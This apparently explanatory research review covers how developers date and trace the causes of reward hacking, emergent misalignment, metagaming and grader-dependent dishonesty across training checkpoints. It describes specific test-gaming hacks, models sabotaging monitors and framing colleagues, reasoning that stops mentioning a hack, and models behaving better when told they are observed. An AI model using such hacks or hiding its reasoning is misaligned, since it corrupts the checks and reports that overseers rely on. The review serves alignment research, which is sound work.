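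Kakati then checked whether standard change-point methods would have detected the declines without knowledge of the factors. These methods raise an alarm when a series shifts away from its earlier level. Kakati applied three of them to eleven signals, including the training loss. Even the best combinations of method and signal, chosen in hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset for only 9 of 26 declines, in runs that mostly lasted 300 epochs. They also raised alarms in some runs without a decline.

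Most of the signals had kept improving while the encoder got worse. One signal flagged most declines on time, but only because Kakati had mistakenly calculated it using knowledge of the factors. A change-point method can therefore help date a trait only if the series it receives changes when the trait appears. It can find the jump in a count of skipped tests, but it may find nothing in the loss. Kakati tested only three methods, so others might do better with the same signals.

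*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies such methods to a more suitable series, which measures a language model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences at saved checkpoints. It interprets each change point as a qualitative transition in the model. Kakati's results are a reason to test such interpretations on runs with a known transition before relying on them.

A detector can also identify hacking runs accurately but flag them late. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shared computing service that stops a training run after two consecutive declines in a separate evaluation score. This rule caught 99.3% of the hacking runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Detection was fairly easy because the simulator gave every hacking run a score that peaked and then fell.

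By default, the service evaluated each run after every 15% of its training. It therefore needed at least 15% of the run after the peak to observe two declines, or 150 steps in a run of 1,000. Evaluating every 5% saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1% because the alarm came late.

### From planted flaws to real ones

CHERRL's results come from one small model, with one planted feature per run. Each feature adds words or a structure that a text search can find, and the detection agent's tools include checks for known shortcuts of this kind. A model that adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward might leave no such trace. In a real run, several shortcuts could also become more common at overlapping times, and an agent might report the onset of the most visible one, as Claude Code seems to have done when it blamed answer length.

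All six logs contained a hack, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the detectors would report one in a healthy run. The two runs in which the model never exploited the bonus would have been suitable for testing this. False alarms could well be a serious problem, because two of the newest models that Shen and colleagues tested reported mistakes in 8 out of 10 and 10 out of 10 successful attempts.

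In one respect, the test was harder than many real investigations, because it required discovering the trait from the logs. A developer who already knows that the model switches off tests can directly count how often it does so, much as Wang and colleagues did to set their reference dates. The remaining uncertainty then comes mostly from errors in the count and from the choice of threshold, which moved the date by 4 to 142 steps in these runs.

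The detectors also searched logged answers rather than testing saved checkpoints. A log has answers from every step, whereas a checkpoint search adds sampling error and can't locate the onset more precisely than the gap between checkpoints. No published study seems to have planted a trait, saved checkpoints during training, and measured how close a checkpoint search comes to the known onset.

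## What checkpoint comparisons have shown about broader dispositions

The traits planted in CHERRL could all be detected by counting something, such as a phrase or a fixed format, but many of the traits that developers worry about can't be. For example, a word search can't show that a model would disable its own monitoring if it had the chance. Researchers instead test each checkpoint in invented scenarios or look for signs of the trait in its reasoning. Developers can plot the results of either method to estimate when the trait appeared, but the curve may not match how the disposition itself changed.

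### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes starts to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and said that humans should be enslaved.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking has the same effect, using programming environments from Anthropic's own training. According to Golechha and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with open models, the model learned about the available hacks either from its prompt or from earlier training on invented documents about them, in which case the prompt didn't mention the hacks. The model then learned to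 hack during reinforcement learning. The researchers used six evaluations to test for misalignment outside the training tasks, for example by giving the model a chance to disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov summarise Anthropic's result as strong and consistent misalignment on all the evaluations, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors.

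Golechha and colleagues trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on competition problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. They left three hacks open: exiting the program before the tests run, making every comparison in Python come out as equal, and changing the test report to "passed".

When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack anyway in most runs. When the knowledge came from documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models failed to. The Olmo runs with documents had these rates of misaligned answers:

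| Run | Betley's questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first seed | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

(The overall scores equal the four rates added up and divided by six, as if the two evaluations that the researchers dropped had scored zero.)

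In the first run, framing a colleague accounts for 84% of the overall score, so a developer who used that score to date the onset of "misalignment" would mostly be dating one behaviour in one scenario. The same model might never cross a 5% threshold on Betley's questions.

These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judges often marked gibberish or confused answers from open models as misaligned, so they used a stricter judge that flags only clear cases, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking. They dropped one evaluation because most open models couldn't decode the cipher it used, and another because its judge treated "I do not have goals" as a sign of misalignment. Some of the gap between the two studies therefore comes from differences in measurement, but the stricter judge doesn't explain why framing a colleague was so much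 more common than the other misaligned behaviours. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models may have memorised three hacks that work on every problem without learning anything more general, and that open models may associate hacking with bad character less strongly than Claude does.

Anthropic's experiment is closer to how companies train their models, but outsiders can't inspect its model or environments. The replication used smaller models and artificial environments, but anyone can download its results. Judging by both experiments, reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment, though how much depends heavily on the model and the test.

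Each figure in the table also comes from a single checkpoint, which for most runs Golechha and colleagues picked by hand just after hacking had peaked. They published misalignment results for every checkpoint of only one run, an Olmo 7B trained on the documents. One curve can't establish how regularly misalignment follows hacking, though others could evaluate the released checkpoints to produce some of the missing curves.

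Researchers who evaluate only one late checkpoint can also attribute a trait to the wrong stage of training. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, training on the invented documents alone raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues reported no such rise in their model. Someone who compared the final Olmo 32B with the original base model would attribute the whole increase to reinforcement learning, although part of it was already present at step 0.

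### When two traits rise together

If a developer has the full curves, and hacking and misalignment rise at the same checkpoint, the hacking may have caused the misalignment. But a change in the task mix, or general drift in the model after thousands of updates, could instead have raised both.

Researchers can partly test whether hacking caused a rise in misalignment between checkpoints by training a second model in the same way with the hacks disabled and running the same tests on it. If misalignment rises there too, hacking can't be the whole explanation. Golechha and colleagues trained such controls, and Olmo 32B ended clearly more misaligned than its control. Olmo 7B had the highest misalignment scores, but its control had also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the evidence that hacking was responsible is weaker for Olmo 7B.

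Hacking can also increase without emergent misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 to hack by reinforcement learning alone, with no documents or hints. In an unfamiliar environment, where the model could speed up its work by taking more processors than it should have, hacking rose steadily over the run. Yet the models scored about zero on Anthropic's six evaluations, apart from occasional monitor disruption by Kimi, which it had also shown before this training. Both models developed emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples, so neither was immune to it.

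So hacking isn't sufficient for wider misalignment, but it could still have caused it in Anthropic's run. Yudelson and Ivanov report that preventing the hacking there also remedied the misalignment, which is much better evidence of causation than both traits appearing at the same point in training.

A model can also score zero on a misalignment test when a change is already under way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. The model scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, but an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" was more active on the test prompts than in a model trained without those examples. A reward-hacking version of o3-mini also scored 0% on the main measure but sabotaged oversight more often in a separate test.

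### When the reasoning stops mentioning the hack

Golechha and colleagues found a case where dating a trait by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, fails. Under this method, if a model first wrote "let's cheat" at step 600, a reader would date the trait to that step.

Some developers add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, which discourages the model from drifting too far from the way it wrote at the start. For a passage the model has just written, the penalty is

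penalty = β × ln(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

where β sets the strength. With no penalty, Olmo 32B usually described the hack in its reasoning before using it. With β at 0.02, it still learned to hack, but its reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem.

The likely reason is that the penalty applies to the reasoning as well as the code. Suppose a sentence announcing the hack is 1,000 times more likely under the current model than under the starting model. Its penalty is 0.02 × ln(1,000), or about 0.14. The hacking code is penalised too, but it earns the reward for passing the tests. If the model can write that code without the sentence, dropping the sentence avoids its penalty and keeps the reward.

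UK AISI, the British government institute where Golechha and colleagues work, repeated the comparison with three random seeds in *Preliminary investigation* (2026) and got the same result each time. The penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the total loss. Applying it only to the code roughly halved the mismatch between reasoning and behaviour, which supports the explanation but leaves the other half unexplained. A second model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reasoned misleadingly in about 70% of cases even without the penalty, and in nearly all cases with it.

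The hack evidently didn't depend on the reasoning. A commenter on Golechha and colleagues' original report ran one of the released checkpoints with no chain of thought, and it still hacked in all 20 samples.

Two runs with similar hacking curves could therefore have very different curves for stated hacking, and a developer who searched the reasoning might find an onset in one run and none in the other. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same gap between hacking and stating it on a bug-fixing task. Models trained in the ordinary way often passed the visible tests by hard-coding a table of answers, but almost never mentioned this in their reasoning. Several changes to the training made models mention it more often but did not eliminate the hacking. A rise in stated hacking in those runs would partly reflect the models' greater willingness to mention it.

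Evaluators can respond by counting what the model does, which works well for hacking because they can inspect the code, but less well for misalignment. UK AISI found misalignment rates about three times as high in models whose reasoning described their hacks as in models whose reasoning did not. Repeatedly writing out an intention to cheat may teach a model to misbehave more broadly. Golechha and colleagues themselves raise another possibility, that the other models are just as misaligned but their misalignment might go undetected because the judge has less evidence when a model hides its reasons.

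### Reasoning about the grader in o3 and GPT-5.6

The most detailed published comparison of a broad tendency across a large commercial run is the o3 study of metagaming. Metagaming is reasoning about grading and oversight that the scenario doesn't mention. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI and Apollo Research, had a language model read the chains of thought from the run's checkpoints. Metagaming rose over the run, both on alignment scenarios and on some of OpenAI's internal engineering tasks.

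In the researchers' 2025 study of training against scheming, the rate at which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model had never trained on the scenarios used to measure this, so it wasn't simply learning to recognise them. OpenAI adds that the model did not get significantly better at telling real tasks from tests when asked afterwards. Its readiness to mention testing probably changed more than its ability to recognise a test.

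In one experiment, whether evaluation awareness rose over training depended on a single detail of the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment. The rate of evaluation awareness rose significantly over training under many definitions of the term. When they changed the scenario so that scoring below that level would block deployment, the rise disappeared. A developer who ran only the second version would have concluded that evaluation awareness did not increase during this run.

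Misbehaviour did not increase with metagaming. In a scenario where the model can give a safety board a false copy of its earlier survey answers, reasoning about oversight increased over the run, while the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it began. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare across the training environments, so it is unlikely that metagaming increased because hacking spread. The researchers looked for the kind of malicious persona seen in emergent misalignment and found none.

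Stated metagaming can also fall during training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares early and late stages in the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. On the training tasks, metagaming varied a lot between datasets but rose slightly overall. On some evaluations it fell significantly, and on others it was low throughout. The finished model metagamed slightly more than GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Someone who saw only the evaluations where metagaming fell would conclude that training was removing the habit.

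OpenAI publishes the change over training partly because this reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought. GPT-5.6 Sol has little deliberate control over its reasoning. When instructed to shape it, for instance by avoiding certain words, the model succeeded in 1.3% of cases where the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Deliberate concealment is therefore unlikely to explain a large fall. But the KL penalty made Olmo's references to hacking disappear without requiring any intent from the model, and other training pressures could make metagaming disappear from the chain of thought in the same way.

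### Changing what the model believes

Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the model on opposite claims about the grader, which allows a test that doesn't rely on the model's words. If the model adjusts its behavior to suit the grader, the two copies should behave differently, whether or not they mention the grader.

The researchers first tried documents about one authority at a time, such as the grader or users. This failed because a model told that one authority liked a coding style often inferred that the others liked it too, so a change in style didn't show which authority it was trying to please. So they wrote documents in which the grader favors one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership favor the opposite, then swapped these preferences for the second copy.

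In the most serious version, the conflict was between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. The two o3 checkpoints broke it at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
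| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The most honest and the most dishonest of the four cases both came from the late checkpoint, and they differed in what the model believed about the grader. An ordinary honesty test, which gives one score per checkpoint, could miss this gap completely. In a second scenario, about falsifying logs, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and much larger at the late one.

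The early gap of 16 points is probably not noise, since its standard error is just under 4 points with about 300 answers in each condition. The tendency already existed at the early checkpoint, so these two checkpoints can't show when it began. Testing more checkpoints would help, but the main experiment on coding style needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, and Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints.

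Better learning of the documents at later checkpoints probably does not explain why the gap grew. It should also have widened the gaps for documents describing a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law, but those gaps changed comparatively little over training.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but in three of four evaluations it found that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's weak training and to the starting model's lean towards the grader. If the method itself is biased towards the grader instead, the measured level of reward-seeking would be too high at each checkpoint, although a constant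 bias wouldn't produce a rise across checkpoints.

Their results also show that the model's stated reasoning may reveal little. In separate tests for reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the promise-breaking results because the tests differ, but a curve of stated reasoning drawn between the two checkpoints would look almost flat.

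Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also look for dispositions there. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's activity during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unstated reasoning about graders grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation was affecting what the model did. A developer could measure such a signal at every checkpoint without training new copies, but would first have to establish that the signal means the same thing early and late in the run.

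### What safety training removes and what it may hide

The o3 checkpoints came from before safety training, and the released model behaved differently. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last capabilities checkpoint with the released o3 on several scenarios:

| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
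| Deliberately scoring badly on a test | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The researchers can't yet tell whether the apparent complete success in the first row means that the model learned to behave well for good reasons or that it learned to stop stating its metagaming. In the other rows, metagaming barely changed in one scenario and more than doubled in the other. If safety training had removed the general habit, metagaming should have fallen more evenly. The comparison also covers everything that happened between the two models, so safety training may not be responsible for every change.

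A model that reasons about its grader could get through safety training by revising its guess about what the grader wants. It would then show the behaviour in the first row only while it believed that someone was checking. Golechha and colleagues saw a hint of this in one of their hacking models. Telling it that it was being evaluated reduced misaligned answers more than telling it to act ethically did. They tested only two models with small samples and aren't confident in the effect. If it is real, a finished model would behave better in any evaluation than it does elsewhere.

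Optimists can point out that good behaviour in a released model is valuable whatever produced it, and that stated metagaming appears very rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of production ChatGPT traffic. The rate of unstated metagaming is unknown.

The belief test could help settle this. If the released model's honesty still depended on what it thought the grader rewarded, safety training would have changed its guesses about the grader and left the disposition in place. Højmark and colleagues haven't published this comparison for o3, because all four of their checkpoints lacked safety training. They also tested the released version of GPT-OSS 120B, which had been through OpenAI's full post-training. On one coding-style preference, it favoured the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and further training to hack raised this to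 86. Without a checkpoint from before the original post-training, it is unclear whether that training had reduced the tendency or never affected it.

Hidden traits also complicate the search for an onset. OpenAI has seen reasoning about reward increase again when it gave safety-trained models more capabilities training, though it hasn't studied this in depth. In such a run, the trait might be absent from the first checkpoint's answers and common by the last, so a search would find a clear window. The rollouts in that window could explain why the trait came back, but the rollouts that first taught it would be in an earlier run. A developer who kept a checkpoint from before the safety training can test whether the trait was already present then.

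## Whether the window contains the cause

Suppose the developer of the model that switches off tests has read the rollouts in the window from step 650 to step 675 and found that most of the reward for skipped tests came from one set of tasks. The developer can conclude that those rollouts caused the trait only if earlier training had built little of the habit, its source lies in this run, and the model would not have picked it up from other tasks anyway.

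### Rewards that come before the window

At the start of the example run, the model switches off tests in 0.5% of its rollouts, or about five of the 1,024 in each step. Most of these hacks have no other hack in their group of sixteen, which is when a successful hack gets its largest advantage.

| | Start of the run | Middle of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.5% | 19.5% |
| Hacks per step | 5 | 200 |
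| Average advantage of each hack | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Advantages of all hacks in a step, added up | 19 | 380 |

(These figures assume that every hack passes, every honest attempt fails, and the hacks fall at random across the groups. If some honest attempts pass, the early hacks gain much less.)

A single early hack therefore gets about twice the push of one in the window, but the total push per step is about twenty times as large in the window. The second comparison could support the view that the window contains the cause, but the 200 hacks per step exist only because training had already rewarded earlier ones. Linear interpolation between the tested checkpoints gives about 24,000 hacks before step 650 and about 5,000 inside the window. Those 5,000 explain much of the rise from 17% to 22%, but not the earlier rise from 0.5% to 17%.

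Growth of this kind can start from almost nothing. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments in which a model with one billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest. The reward included a hidden bonus for one particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. Each row below is a separate run with a different word:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half contain it |
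|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

With 128 stories per step, the starting model would mention Tuesday about once every five steps, which was often enough for training to reinforce it. A developer who searched this run with a 20% threshold would find a late window, long after the first rewarded mentions of Tuesday.

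The starting shares for the rarest words are uncertain. All the shares match whole counts out of 640 stories, which would mean only 1, 2 and 3 stories for Tuesday, copper and ocean. The broad pattern is still plausible, because the slowest word was far slower than the fastest. This pattern is also compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding that the initial hacking rate doesn't determine when hacking starts, because Prime Intellect changed only the word and kept the model and training settings the same, whereas the comparisons in SimHack include different starting models and recipes.

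### A source before reinforcement learning

Reading every rollout back to step 0 may still miss the source of a trait. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a trait can enter earlier, through the example answers that developers use to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

Their task is a number puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file with its solution and the file that tests it, so it can pass without solving the puzzle. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example answers, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, for instance by making the test always return "True". Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it couldn't find a solution.

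Without the example answers, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on those answers before running reinforcement learning. These models still cheated close to 0% of the time when reinforcement learning began, but cheating resurfaced within 100 steps. In two of the larger ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it peaked at 80% to 90%. Some models were resistant, and Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat.

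A checkpoint search on one of the affected runs would show that the starting model didn't cheat and that cheating appeared within a clear window, where the rollouts would show it earning reward. From these accurate findings, the developer would probably blame the flawed tests. That would be only partly right. Reinforcement learning did amplify the cheating, but most of the models encountered the same flawed tests without learning to exploit them.

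The strongest evidence comes from a rerun in which the researchers removed all the cheating examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles honestly. For this model, the near-constant cheating in the original run therefore depended on fewer than 200 examples it had seen before that run began.

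The examples also affected the timing. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues gave three smaller models 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. The models trained on 5% cheats were the slowest to start cheating in reinforcement learning. In Llama 3.2 3B, the cheating rate reached about 80% with all three shares, and the share determined only how quickly it reached that level. The timing of a window can therefore depend partly on training data from before the run.

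A trait that already exceeds the threshold at step 0 is a cruder sign of an outside source. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes very short GRPO runs, with 320 responses each, from two checkpoints fine-tuned on different mixtures of examples. Reinforcement learning raised the share of hacked responses from 56.2% to 97.8% for one mixture and from 61.2% to 99.5% for the other. Both onsets fall at step 0 under the 50% threshold that Deng and colleagues use. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* warns that changing the mixture also changes how the model responds to later training, so comparing the two mixtures doesn't isolate the effect of the starting share of hacked responses. The same caution applies to the 5%, 10% and 20% comparison, but not to the conclusion that the cheating examples mattered.

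When the starting rate is close to zero, the form of the hack may help show whether the window contains the cause. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the cheating examples, tampered with the test file in nearly all its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat in reinforcement learning alone, never did this and instead changed the target number in the puzzle to one it could reach. These are different models, so the examples may not explain the whole difference. Still, if the first hacks in a window closely resemble something in the fine-tuning data, the developer should examine that data before blaming the rollouts.

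### Signs that come before the behaviour

If something in the model changes before the behaviour becomes common, a developer could date that earlier change and look for the cause around it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report such a change in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a problem with a finished solution and asked whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the model might exploit the tests. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5.

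The three scores rose in that order, all before hacking became frequent. When a checkpoint had high scores but little hacking, heavy hacking tended to follow later in training, so the scores predicted hacking better than the current hacking rate did alone. The researchers also found directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the three abilities. Removing these directions reduced hacking, which is evidence that the abilities contribute to it, but this doesn't show which rollouts taught the model those abilities.

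One of their examples shows why those rollouts might be hard to recognise. At step 40, the model solves a sorting problem by returning an object that compares equal to anything, and its reasoning treats this as legitimate. At step 80 its reasoning is uncertain, and by step 140 it writes that the trick doesn't solve the problem but will pass. Someone looking for deliberate cheating would start at step 140 and miss the rewards that came a hundred steps earlier. EleutherAI's early exploits, which looked accidental, suggest the same thing.

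*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIFT, a method that uses gradients to find early signs of reward hacking. GRIFT computes the gradient of each answer's reasoning, compresses it, and sorts the answers into two clusters. Someone then reads 16 typical answers from each cluster to decide which one contains the hacking. In one test, a maths problem's ID number secretly contained the answer. GRIFT detected the model's reliance on the ID from the earliest checkpoints, while a language model reading the reasoning did poorly until the hacking became obvious in the text. A developer who dated this hack by reading answers would therefore conclude that it started later than it did.

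A hack like that can also be exposed without gradients. The researchers established the true labels by putting a wrong answer in the ID number and checking whether the model still solved the problem. A developer with saved checkpoints can run the same test on each one, which would show directly when the model began relying on the ID number.

There is also evidence that looking inside the model can add very little. In a small experiment with a flawed checker for arithmetic problems, a model with half a billion parameters learned to copy a wrong answer from the prompt. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, identified the copied answers almost perfectly, but comparing the answer with the prompt identified all of them. The probe did little better than chance before the model had written anything, when an early warning would have been useful.

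These results are compatible. The arithmetic probe classified answers the model was already giving, in which the hack was easy to see. Beigi and colleagues used a much larger model and forecast what it would do at later checkpoints. For a trait that a program can count, such as switched-off tests, a probe probably won't give a better estimate of when the trait appeared, but it might show that the developer should start reading earlier.

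Some measures can be computed early but don't predict whether a trait will appear. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, the trend in the log-probability of example exploits predicted which exploits would become common no better than chance. EleutherAI also spaced its checkpoints logarithmically, so four of the eight it tested came from the first 27 of 282 steps. This spacing helps when a trait multiplies from a very low level, because evenly spaced checkpoints can miss most of the early growth.

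### Chance and the other prompts

Even if the trait began to spread in the window, the rollouts there may not explain why it began then. In the runs of Deng and colleagues, the onset varied even between repeats of one recipe, with the same settings and the same problems at each step.

They repeated eight recipes and predicted the onset in some runs of each recipe from its other runs. The error was 9% for a recipe that put easy problems first and 45% for one that put the most hackable problems last. It was zero for a recipe with a low learning rate, probably because those runs never reached 50% and so were all assigned the final step as their onset.

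If a particular batch of problems at step 660 triggered the spread, the onset should fall near step 660 whenever the developer repeats the run with the problems in the same order. If the onset moves by a hundred steps, that batch probably did not trigger the spread. The model may have happened to write a few successful hacks earlier in one run than in another.

Effects also pass between prompts. SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues built, keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the model solves it, that it hacks it, or that it does something else. At each simulated step, the program draws outcomes for the scheduled problems and then updates the probabilities for all problems:

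new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

The factor α strengthens or weakens tendencies that already exist, and β adds new ones. Both depend on every outcome in the batch, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. The researchers fitted these effects to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the median onset for the eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter one. The average error was 11.3%, less than half the error from using five real runs. The comparison hardly changes if the recipe with zero error is left out (12.9% against 26.9%).

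The learned β values also rank problems by how strongly a rewarded hack on them spreads to others. The top-ranked problem is about colouring a grid, and the model's code for it returned the right numbers for three particular grids and 0 for all others. If the ranking is right, a developer who sorts the window's rewards by task could blame the tasks where hacking is now common and overlook an earlier task it spread from. But accurate forecasts of the overall onset don't prove that the simulator has identified the right problems. Retraining without the top-ranked problems would test this, but Deng and colleagues report no such run.

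The researchers retrained the model with the problems in different orders. They compared four ordinary orders (random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last) with four they designed by hand and selected using the simulator. In real training, the selected orders delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, nearly doubling the time before hacking took over. The model also gave 4.7% more honest correct answers, in relative terms, before the onset. The researchers chose the four orders before training on them, so they weren't picking the best results afterwards.

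All eight orders used the same problems with the same loophole, so the order itself affected when hacking took over. Putting easy problems first led to hacking earlier than many of the other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because the hard problems are then grouped late in the run, where hacks compete with few successful honest answers.

Prime Intellect found a similar effect when it varied the difficulty of the visible task and kept the hidden bonus for the word "silver". Half the answers contained the word by step 38 when the model had to meet every requirement to score at all, by step 47 when only the easiest requirement counted, and by step 77 when the score was an average over seven requirements. In the first two cases, the model could hardly improve its score on the visible task, so using "silver" was the main way to gain reward.

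### Restarting from before the window

The direct way to test a suspected cause is to restart training from a checkpoint saved before the window, with the suspected part of training changed. Leave-one-out estimates approximate the effect of such a change for a single rollout, but a restart can measure the effect of a whole set of tasks.

In the example, the developer suspects one set of tasks whose grader counts a skipped test as passed. Restarting at step 650 would be too late to learn much about the origin, because prevalence is already 17%. At step 500 it is 4%, and at step 250 it is 1%. Starting from step 500, the developer would train three sets of runs:

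- one with nothing changed;
- one in which the grader counts skipped tests as failures on the suspected tasks;
- one with the same correction on an equally large set of other tasks.

The unchanged runs show what happens when training continues from that checkpoint with new random draws. The third set tests whether correcting any tasks at all would have the same effect. All the runs need the optimizer's state as well as the weights.

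Correcting the grader is a cleaner change than deleting the tasks, because deleting them would also remove honest practice and alter the mix of problems. With the corrected grader, a group of one hack and fifteen honest failures no longer affects the model. But the developer should not add new requirements at the same time. When Prime Intellect told its model not to use the letter "v", which rules out "silver", the hidden word took over more readily because the rule made the visible task harder.

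Each version needs several runs. Suppose the onset varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 50 steps. With five runs per version, the 95% margin on the difference between two average onsets is about 73 steps, so the test could miss a 50-step delay. Twenty runs per version would reduce the margin to about 32 steps. If some runs never reach the threshold, comparing prevalence at a fixed step is safer than comparing onsets.

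Suppose the trait stays rare when the developer corrects the suspected tasks, but spreads as before in the other two sets. Then rewards from the suspected tasks after step 500 were necessary for it to spread on schedule. This doesn't show that those rewards were sufficient, or that they originally taught the model the trick. The comparison also tests the effect of the tasks over the rest of the run, not just during the original window. To test the window alone, the developer would correct the grader only from step 650 to step 675, then restore the original grader. In the example this would probably cause only a short delay, because the model would resume hacking from about 17%.

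If the trait spreads just as fast after the correction, the habit may already have been strong enough by step 500 to keep spreading, other tasks may reward it too, or the runs may vary too much to show a difference. Restarting from step 250 would test the first explanation, and correcting the grader on all tasks at once would test the second. Each kind of hack also needs its own count, because Beigi and colleagues found that when they blocked some flaws, the model exploited others that still earned reward. The total might therefore barely change even if the correction worked on the hack it targeted.

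No published study seems to have done all three steps of the test on a language model: finding the window in which an unintended trait appeared, restarting from before it with the suspected tasks corrected, and comparing several seeds. Hu and colleagues repeated single rounds of training without the records they suspected, but mainly in games and control tasks. Nautiyal removed rewarded rollouts and retrained, but had planted the trait. The *Countdown-Code* rerun is the clearest causal result for reward hacking, but it changed only the examples used before reinforcement learning.

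Wang, Pham and colleagues come closest to a restart. They stopped reinforcement learning at an early checkpoint, step 10 for maths and step 20 for programming, when hacking was under way but not yet dominant. They had that checkpoint answer the training problems again, kept the answers that earned reward, and used GRIFT to remove suspected hacks. Then they fine-tuned the checkpoint on what was left. The table gives the share of test problems that the model solved without relying on the leaked hint:

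| | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before the restart | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuning on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% |

On maths, fine-tuning on a random selection of answers was enough to prevent the collapse to 5.7%, so most of the benefit came from replacing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. Removing the suspected hacks added only about 5 points. On programming, the random selection did no better than continued reinforcement learning, so the 7-point gain from GRIFT's selection is better evidence that the hacked answers caused the damage. Neither result shows what would have happened if reinforcement learning had continued without the hacked answers, because fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers stops the loop in which each hack makes further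 hacks more likely.

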